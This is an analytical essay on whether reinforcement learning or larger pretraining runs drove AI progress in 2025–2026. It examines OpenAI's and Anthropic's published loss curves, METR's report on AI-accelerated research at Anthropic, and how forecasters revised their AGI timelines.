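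WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each task and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under such restrictions. If that is the reason, RL has sped up progress mainly on the kinds of work that companies train for, and has carried over poorly even to similar kinds of programming. RL alone would then be less likely to automate most office jobs, where answers are often hard to check. The evidence is thin, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a modest change of pace.

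The catch-up argument predicts a second bend, downwards. Before reasoning models the ECI rose 6 points a year, and afterwards 14, so RL and the changes that came with it added about 8. If three-quarters of that disappeared when RL caught up with pretraining, the pace should have dropped to roughly 8 points a year. Taking the middle of 2025 as the turning point, when Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI's scores can be split in two:

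| Period | Rise in the best score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 14.9 |

The pace did not change. Given Epoch AI's margin of error for Claude Fable 5, the later figure could be between 11 and 19, but even the lower end is well above 8. No model released between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, although continuing the trend would have meant reaching about 164. Two months is too short a time to conclude much from that.

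The trend may have stayed steady because most companies caught up later than xAI, in which case the slowdown is still to come. Better methods and better problems may also have made each FLOP of RL worth more. A third possibility is that pretraining took over from RL. RL and other post-training produced almost all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, but that was when RL compute was easiest to multiply. OpenAI's loss then began to fall much faster in early 2026, just when gains from RL should have been slowing according to the catch-up argument. We therefore can't tell from the steady trend how well RL would have done by itself.

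### Anthropic's faster year

Anthropic seems to have sped up again, well after reasoning models arrived. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

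The main public measurement, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

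Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI doing AI research, for example by writing code and running experiments. It called this very uncertain, and thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the guess is right, the acceleration is not a one-time gain from RL, and it could be self-reinforcing, because better AI would speed up AI research further.

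In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the removed evidence, works out what the guess would require. Capabilities grow with both training compute and better methods, so she calculates that if AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding new methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find over time, which raises her estimate of the present boost to about tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally put it at about twelvefold.

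That is a lot to explain with one benchmark index, and its shape is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos, the company's largest class of model, and no other change of pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that reading. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well.

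Epoch AI's public scores have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 16 points a year until Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, or 1.3 times as fast. If the second period instead ends twelve days later, with Claude Fable 5, the rate is 22 points a year, or 1.8 times as fast. Because one release changes the result that much, it is hard to tell whether the trend became faster or had a single jump.

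### One speed-up for each company?

The blogger nostalgebraist replied to METR with a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but nostalgebraist points out that this was a change at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same amount. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and neither is improving at four times its old pace.

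The usual explanation for OpenAI's speed-up was large-scale reasoning RL. Nobody credited the speed-up to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later, similar speed-up should need a different cause, when Anthropic might have scaled up its RL a year after OpenAI did.

OpenAI's scores lend this some support. If coding agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, they would probably have helped OpenAI too, since it had agents of comparable quality. But on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

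Another LessWrong user, Grendel1209 (2026), draws a similar lesson in *Grendel1209's Shortform* from data that OpenAI published in November. Researchers there were using about ten times as many AI tokens as in July, and each contributor was changing far more lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If experiments limit the pace of research, the extra code may not have sped it up much. However, the experiments could also have become larger or better chosen, which a count would not show.

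The weak point in nostalgebraist's account is its timing. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, in the middle of the period that METR used as its baseline. The account therefore works only if Anthropic kept its RL small for most of that year and then expanded it sharply. This is possible, but Anthropic has not published its RL compute. METR saw internal data on RL and on the compute used for each kind of training, and still thought AI was the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic removed the reasoning behind that view, so readers can't check it.

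The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic's speed-up came from scaling up RL, its scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line for a while, then slow down as the company's total compute limits further RL scaling. If AI research assistants caused it, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve, and OpenAI's line should start to steepen too. One year of scores, with a possible jump in the middle, is consistent with either explanation.

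Anthropic's experience shows that fast progress doesn't require every new model to come from a much larger run. According to its chief science officer, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under five times GPT-4's training compute. But Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell by 13 per cent between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 5.5, so it was applying RL to steadily better base models.

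## Did the large runs of 2026 deliver?

OpenAI's base models improved more in 2026 than in the three years before, and Anthropic's improved too. The published evidence strongly supports the conclusion that loss kept falling. From the new loss curves, people also credit the fall to more compute and to AI systems helping with research, but the published evidence for either cause is not strong. The improvement may therefore not be the payoff from scale that GPT-4.5 failed to deliver.

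### Four models and one limit on their size

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and later sold models of the same class, with stronger safeguards, under the name Claude Fable. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier top models, which suggests that it is several times larger. But price is a weak guide to training compute, because companies charge what customers will pay, and a large model trained on little text can take less compute than a small one trained on a lot.

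In December Anthropic gave a rough upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, which is too little for them to count as large runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's chief architect, wrote that many took far less and that some models under 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心. Mythos could be an exception to the limit, but Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 were mainly Mythos and Fable.

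The disclosure also helps Anthropic's case on policy. Laws in California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, known inside the company as Spud, in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI published the models' progress in loss but not their training compute. Raschka welcomed the loss figures but said he would still love to see them plotted against training FLOP.

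Nobody has credibly estimated any of these runs at a hundred times GPT-4's compute. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at about 24 times. Dean had forecast for *AI 2027* that a run at 190 times would finish by February 2026. OpenAI may have carried out a run that big without saying so, but on the public evidence, the hundredfold test has not taken place.

The 2026 models are much better than those of 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, while OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025, scores 149. Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones, so the three-point gap between the two newest models is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 is better.

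### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from the company's own codebase. 机器之心 gives exact values for several of them:

| Model | Release | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
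| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Internal model | Unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-4's perplexity of 2.48 means that it was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about two and a half equally likely ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's perplexity is 2.14. Storing 1,000 tokens of the test code would take at least 164 bytes with GPT-4 as the compressor and 137 bytes with GPT-6.2 Astra.

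The gain from 40 to 47 per cent, after three and a half years of work, compounds over a long text. GPT-6.2 Astra is about three million times more likely than GPT-4 to reproduce a 100-token function from the test code exactly in one attempt. The chance is still negligible, and this comparison doesn't measure usefulness, because a useful model only needs to write a correct function, not that particular one. But compounding explains how a modest fall in average loss could accompany a large change in what a model can do.

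The series also includes a figure that was missing when people argued about GPT-4.5: its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. For a tenfold increase in compute, the Chinchilla formula predicts a fall of 0.041 with the published constants and 0.028 with the corrected ones. Those predictions are for ordinary text, whereas these losses are on OpenAI's code, and GPT-4.5 may have used only three times as much compute as GPT-4o. Still, loss fell about as much as one would have guessed, so users' disappointment was not a sign that the scaling law had failed.

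OpenAI then returned to smaller base models, and its loss went back up. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 125.8 to 152.0, so most of that gain must have come from work done after pretraining. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 only reached about the level of GPT-4.5. Most of the year's fall in loss came from the models after Spud.

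### Mathematics near 0.76

Pachocki's post links points on this curve to new abilities. APPSO's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the models showed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics when loss was below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. When loss reached about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the company's Slack threads.

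A smooth improvement can produce a sudden change like this because one wrong step can ruin a long proof. If a model's reliability on each step of a 100-step proof rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its success rate rises from one attempt in 38,000 to one in 170.

It is less clear that loss made the difference. The models with a loss near 0.76 were also the newest, so they had the latest reasoning RL and probably spent more compute on each problem. Loss alone can be misleading, as OpenAI's earlier models show. o3 was far better at mathematics than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. To show that 0.76 is a real threshold, OpenAI would need to give the same post-training to base models with losses above and below it.

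The threshold can't be applied to other companies' models either. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, with about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic measures loss differently, which puts all its values below 0.32, so there is no way to tell whether Claude had passed the equivalent of 0.76.

Pachocki expects another set of transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That is a perplexity of about 2, at which the model is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect new abilities at 2 in particular. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The thresholds so far were identified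 in hindsight from existing models, so the next one is a guess about when new abilities will appear, and Pachocki doesn't say what they would be.

### Seven times faster

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. 机器之心 puts the plausible speed-up at roughly 4 to 10 times.

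Scaling laws alone would lead one to expect a slowdown. Suppose a company's loss is 0.10 above the floor and its compute grows fivefold every year. With the published Chinchilla constants, each year removes 22 per cent of the reducible loss that is left:

| Year | Reducible loss at the start | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.013 |

Steady exponential growth in compute therefore makes loss fall more and more slowly. In the formula, the speed of the fall depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, so a sevenfold speed-up requires raising the annual growth factor to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing threefold a year, it would have to grow 3⁷, or about 2,200-fold, a year. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year because pretraining had stalled, it would have to grow 1.5⁷, or about 17-fold. How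 surprising the speed-up is depends heavily on how fast effective compute was growing before 2026.

### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

One possible source of error is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o used the newer o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large. A larger vocabulary usually fits more text into each token, so the model makes fewer but harder predictions. If tokens became 5 per cent longer and OpenAI did not correct for it, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 on the old scale. The flat stretch after GPT-4 would then hide some real progress, and the later bend would look sharper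 than it was.

A change of tokeniser can't easily explain the fall in loss. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 13 per cent lower than that of GPT-4.5, which came after OpenAI's switch to o200k. To produce that difference with no improvement in prediction, OpenAI would have had to switch again to a tokeniser with tokens about 13 per cent shorter, whereas the switch to o200k made tokens longer.

Ord's objection about code is harder to dismiss. Companies now train models on more code than before, so a test made only of code may overstate how much the models have improved in general. If AI tools wrote some of the test code, newer models may also predict it better simply because they have seen more code in that style.

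Ivanov found that the choice of text hardly affected his results for open-weight models, which partly addresses this objection. But results from individual datasets did not always agree so closely, and OpenAI's series uses only one dataset. His models also differed from OpenAI's, which may have shifted further towards code.

Benchmark scores give some support to Ord's worry. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 27 points more than o3 with a loss 0.141 lower, or about 1.9 points for each 0.01, and some of those points came from 19 months of better post-training. General ability therefore rose much less for a given fall in loss than it did between the earlier pair. One would expect this if the models had improved more on OpenAI's code than on everything else, but other explanations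 are possible, including diminishing gains in ability from a given fall in loss.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement is real. According to APPSO, OpenAI reported on 10 November that as pretraining loss fell, its models got better at complex reasoning without writing it out. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this finding but disagrees with OpenAI about its implications. Reasoning RL works largely by improving what a model writes before it answers, so performance without written reasoning is closer to a test of the base model. A quirk of the test code would not have produced these gains.

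The steep line is based on few models, at most six, because at least seven of the 13 in OpenAI's series came out before 2026. The small test set matters less than it seems to, because every model was tested on the same code. An unusually easy sample would be easy for all of them, so most of the error cancels in comparisons between models. The unreleased model, which was not used in the fit, is also consistent with the steep line. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, equal to about two months of progress at the new pace, and a company's internal models are usually a few months ahead of its released ones.

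OpenAI's loss almost certainly fell in 2026, and there is good evidence that it fell faster than before. The sevenfold figure is much less secure, because a problem with either half of the series would change it.

### Anthropic's curve bends less

On 4 December Kaplan responded "in kind" to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. The values below are from 机器之心:

| Model | Date | Loss | Anthropic's index |
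|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
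| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies use different tests, so only changes within each company's series are informative. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), although 机器之心 describes it as a September release.

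机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026, but the figures support a much gentler bend than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.016 a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, and by about 0.022 a year, 1.4 times as fast, between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2. Dating Fable 5.2 to September would raise the second rate to about 0.031 a year, twice the first. Both estimates of the second rate are close to the 0.027 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

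The curve looks steeper with the internal models included, partly because they are plotted at dates before their release. The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2. Even without adjusting for the earlier dates, loss fell by only 0.025 between Mythos Preview in April and the November internal model. That is about 0.043 a year, which is 2.7 times the rate from 2024 to 2026 but far short of a sevenfold change.

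Anthropic's curve strengthens the case that base models kept improving. A change in OpenAI's tokeniser, or a shift towards the kind of code in OpenAI's test, could not have lowered the loss Anthropic measured on its own test. Two competing companies have now published loss series that reach their lowest values in late 2026, which is strong evidence against a plateau in pretraining. Both series are self-reported, and Google has not published one.

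GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out in March 2023. By November 2026, OpenAI's loss had fallen by 16 per cent since GPT-4 and Anthropic's by 24 per cent since Claude 1, though the percentages aren't strictly comparable because different test texts have different floors. Anthropic had made most of its progress by the time of Mythos Preview, while OpenAI made most of its progress afterwards. OpenAI's sharp bend may therefore reflect an unusually slow period at OpenAI more than an unusually fast one for the industry.

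### Two years of progress released at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple explanation along these lines. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied the research that had built up in the meantime, and trained on chips it had not been able to put to good use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time, and Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart.

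gw also considers whether OpenAI had time for this. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's biggest runs take three or four months, and gw puts five or six months between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. That leaves room for a few scale-ups in quick succession, perhaps overlapping. gw doesn't claim that this account is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

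If a company stalled and then caught up, its loss would fall slowly and then quickly, even if its underlying research had progressed steadily. Mark Chen's description of events at OpenAI fits this explanation well. Chen dated the company's effort to rebuild its pretraining to about May 2025, and nine or ten months is a reasonable time for such an effort to produce a new base model. The long-run average also fits. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, twice METR's figure for the slow period and about a quarter of its figure for the fast one.

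Spud fits gw's account less neatly. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had trained in 2024, though one would expect it to be far better if it included two years of research. GPT-5.5 may have reached that loss at a much smaller size, in which case the research reduced cost first and lowered loss only once OpenAI scaled up. gw's account allows for this, but it is a guess without the size of either run.

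The account also predicts that the backlog will eventually run out and that loss will then fall at something like its long-run pace. From the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at METR's recent rate, or in about nine months at 0.04 a year. A base model well below 0.70 by spring 2027 would be hard to explain with research left over from 2024 and 2025.

### How much of the fall came from compute?

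If nothing else had improved, GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed roughly 81 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 to reach its loss, based on OpenAI's figures. GPT-4.5 used about three to ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. Astra's loss is another 0.115 lower, about four times that drop, so the estimate applies the same three- to tenfold increase four times. Both ends of the range are probably too low because returns to compute diminish.

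Even the factor of 81 is implausible. Multiplying GPT-4.5's probable 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 81 gives 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a thousand times GPT-4's compute. A run of that size would take more than six million H100s for 95 days and cost about $30 billion to rent. Better methods and data must have caused much of the fall, unless the measurement exaggerates it. The estimate rests on a single pair of models, but the shortfall is so large that a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

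Anthropic provides more direct evidence, since its loss fell while most of its models, including some at the frontier, stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in capability, and that training compute is a much worse guide to a model's ability than loss. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. dprkay quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

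Compute may still have mattered a great deal outside the final runs. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training text and RL. A company could use several times as many chips without making its final runs any larger.

The evidence that larger runs caused the 2026 drop is therefore weak. Most of the evidence on Anthropic suggests that they didn't, while at OpenAI they probably contributed, though nobody outside the company can say how much. The drop was too large and had too many causes to measure the returns from larger runs. GPT-4.5 remains better evidence that extra compute lowers loss, because OpenAI trained it soon after GPT-4o, before methods had much time to change.

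### Did AI systems speed up the research?

If better methods lowered the loss, AI systems may have helped to find them. According to APPSO, some OpenAI researchers say that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped them. One traced a key insight behind GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining to discussions with Codex. Another had proposed an algorithm that worked properly only after Codex suggested a change.

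These accounts are more relevant than general figures about how much code AI writes because they are first-hand and describe the research in question. But they are two anecdotes from a company that sells Codex, and neither includes an estimate of how much the loss would have fallen without it. Without Codex, a person might have found the same change a week later.

The timing suggests that AI did not start OpenAI's acceleration. In March 2026, a month after METR's estimated turning point, OpenAI's agents could complete only 23 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Pretraining takes months, so OpenAI must have settled the methods for Spud even earlier, when its agents were presumably weaker. By October they could complete 46 per cent, so they could have contributed more to the later models and helped sustain the acceleration.

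METR reached a similar view of Anthropic in its separate report, but could not publish most of its evidence. dprkay notes that one of the Anthropic researchers quoted in the report favoured a different explanation, a factor unrelated to AI that the company removed from the text before publication. Two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest cause.

The loss curves don't show which ideas came from AI and which came from people. The public evidence that AI contributed at OpenAI is a few anecdotes and a plausible sequence of events. That is enough to take the possibility seriously for the models of late 2026, but not enough to attribute any particular share of the fall in loss to AI. Anthropic's smaller bend counts slightly against a large effect so far, since its researchers reported using AI very heavily and the fall in its loss sped up by less than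 a factor of three.

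## How far should one run's results move a timeline forecast?

People argued at length about how disappointing GPT-4.5 was. A forecaster also needs to know how often a model like it would disappoint even if larger runs still worked. If that would happen quite often, one disappointing model is weak evidence that scaling has stalled.

### From a disappointing model to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that scaling has stalled, meaning that ten times the training compute now brings far smaller gains than earlier results predict. A company then releases a model from a large run, and it disappoints people. The forecaster thinks this was 80 per cent likely if scaling has stalled and 40 per cent likely if it hasn't, since a good run can still disappoint because of weak post-training or inflated hopes. All the percentages in this calculation are illustrative.

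Out of 200 such cases, scaling has stalled in 100. The model disappoints in 80 of those and in 40 of the other 100, so scaling has stalled in 80 of the 120 cases where the model disappoints. After a disappointing model, the forecaster's probability of a stall should therefore rise from 50 to 67 per cent.

Now suppose the model had no reasoning RL, while its competitors did. It would probably look weak beside them whether or not scaling had stalled, so the forecaster instead puts the chance of a disappointing result at 90 per cent with a stall and 65 per cent without one. A stall then accounts for 90 of 155 disappointments, so a disappointing result raises the forecaster's probability of a stall to only 58 per cent.

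| | Chance of disappointing if scaling has stalled | Chance if it continues | Belief in a stall after a disappointment | Belief in a stall after a strong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run with reasoning RL | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Large run without it | 90% | 65% | 58% | 22% |

GPT-4.5 belongs in the bottom row. Many people overreacted to its disappointing reception, but a very positive reception would have been highly informative because the model had such a handicap.

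The forecaster still has to turn a belief about scaling into a timeline. They might put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40 per cent if scaling continues and 20 per cent if it has stalled. With even odds of a stall, the overall chance is 30 per cent. It falls to 28 per cent after the results from the model without reasoning RL, and to 27 per cent after those from the model with reasoning RL. Even proof of a stall would lower it only to 20 per cent.

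A forecaster who relies more on pretraining might put the chance at 60 per cent if scaling continues and 5 per cent if it has stalled. The overall chance then starts at 32.5 per cent and falls to 28 or 23 per cent. How far the same result should move a forecast therefore depends on how much the forecast relied on larger runs.

GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Llama 4 Behemoth and GPT-5 are much weaker evidence that scaling has stalled than four separate failures would be. Four failures that each doubled the odds of a stall would raise them from even to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 per cent. But Behemoth used little more compute than Meta's previous largest model, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. A run that isn't much larger is about as likely to disappoint whether or not scaling has stalled, so these two should hardly change the odds. Grok 3 was a large run, but like GPT-4.5 it was compared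 with reasoning models, and by xAI's own figures it improved a good deal on Grok 2.

### When a strong model has several possible causes

The models of 2026 pose the opposite problem. Suppose a strong new model benefits from a larger run, but also from a year of better reinforcement learning (RL), better data and help from AI research assistants. The forecaster might think a strong result 85 per cent likely if scaling continues and 70 per cent likely if it has stalled. A forecaster who started at even odds would then lower the probability of a stall only to 45 per cent. The same success from a model without reasoning RL would have lowered it to 22 per cent.

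The forecaster may still have good reason to expect AGI sooner, because something is producing fast progress even if it isn't the larger run. In *Updates from METR report*, a response to METR's report on Anthropic, Davidson (2026) shows how to divide up such an update. He breaks AI-driven research into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research in total, and more research produces better models.

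Anyone who accepts that progress sped up, and that other inputs such as hiring or compute for experiments did not, must conclude that AI supplied more labour than they had thought, that improvements have become easier to find, or both. Davidson moves strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that automation. He does not attribute the speed-up to larger runs, because growth in Anthropic's training compute had not sped up.

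The preferred explanation for a jump in progress can change as data arrive, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, interprets Anthropic's scores as six months of progress in three. Over the next two months, the pace returned to normal even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin therefore attributed the jump to a bigger pretraining run, as Mythos was rumoured to have five times as many parameters as previous models. He expected similar jumps every year or two, whenever a company trains a new largest model.

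The reasoning was sound, because a larger run should produce a single jump, while AI research assistants should keep the pace high. But as Wiblin acknowledged, it rested on two data points two months apart. By October METR had more scores and thought AI was the main cause of the continuing acceleration. Anthropic's later limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models also makes it uncertain whether Mythos was a large run.

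### The case for longer timelines after GPT-4.5

The clearest argument for a big revision came from a LessWrong forum post, *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*. Its author, Noah, pointed out that scaling laws had persuaded many people to expect AGI soon. If those people now believed that pretraining had stalled, they should reverse much of that shift in their forecasts, and Noah thought most hadn't. Noah cited GPT-4.5's reception and withdrawal and the disappointment with Grok 3, and described the conclusion as "a vibe" rather than a quantitative estimate.

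Noah did not think people should return all the way to their old forecasts. Longer thinking and better algorithms had proved more powerful than expected, and AI had come closer to automating AI research.

The post bases its argument on the idea that opposite results should move a belief by equal amounts in opposite directions. That is true only when both results are equally likely. In the example without reasoning RL, a disappointment raises belief in a stall by 8 points and a success lowers it by 28, because a success was much less likely. The successes of GPT-3 and GPT-4 could therefore justify a large move towards short timelines without GPT-4.5 justifying an equally large move back.

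Noah's conditional claim still holds after this correction. Someone who expected AGI soon mainly because of pretraining, and then became convinced that pretraining had stalled, should have changed their forecast a lot. But the premise that pretraining had stalled was wrong, or at least premature, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models both reached new lows in loss during 2026.

One commenter on the post agreed with Noah and added that post-training might not scale as pretraining had, because reinforcement learning can be unstable and hard to apply to complex tasks. OpenAI's record offers a little support for this. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 that December, while its base models barely improved, its best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 to 152, or about 6 points a year. The pace recovered in 2026, when loss was falling again. However, a two-point gain is within the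 margin of error, and earlier OpenAI models had gained much more with equally little change in loss.

The strongest objection, made in another reply, was that GPT-4.5 should be compared with models that already used several times as much compute as GPT-4, which left a difference of only about threefold. The systems expected for 2028 to 2030 would have 120 to 250 times the computing power of the one used for GPT-4.5. The reply called it "not very convincing" to judge a 120-fold increase by a threefold one.

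The reply suggested comparing GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models that used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining. Allowing for their more efficient designs, GPT-4.5 had an estimated 70 to 140 times as much effective compute. That is closer to the size of the increase that matters, but the comparison is still imperfect because R1 is a reasoning model, GPT-4.5 isn't, and the three companies used different data and methods.

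This reply was right that a threefold increase can't settle the matter, but the guess that GPT-5 might be about the size of GPT-4.5 and use long reasoning was probably wrong.

A third reply was that pretraining only needs to scale until it produces a base model good enough for reinforcement learning to turn into an automated AI researcher. Noah largely accepted this, and it has held up best. By late 2026 forecasters were shortening their timelines mainly because AI seemed to be speeding up AI research at one company, which said most of its models had not come from large runs.

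### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

The most complete record comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI since 2018, usually with the reasons they gave at the time. They define AGI as AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. The table also includes forecast changes by Wiblin and by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

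| Date | Forecaster | Change | Reasons given | Were training runs among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI in 2028, not 2027 | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work; "the pretraining slowdown" | Partly |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI in 2031, not 2032 | Results of a new timelines model | No |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI in 2033, not 2031 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers | No |
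| August 2025 | Greenblatt | 15%, not 25%, for full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | No big jump in task length; weaker returns from pretraining | Partly |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI at the end of 2029, not 2028 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt | Partly |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI in 2035, not 2033 | Early results of another model | No |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AGI about 1.5 years sooner | Faster growth in task length; better coding agents | No |
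| July 2026 | Wiblin | AGI about a year sooner | Five reasons, including Mythos's larger run | Partly |
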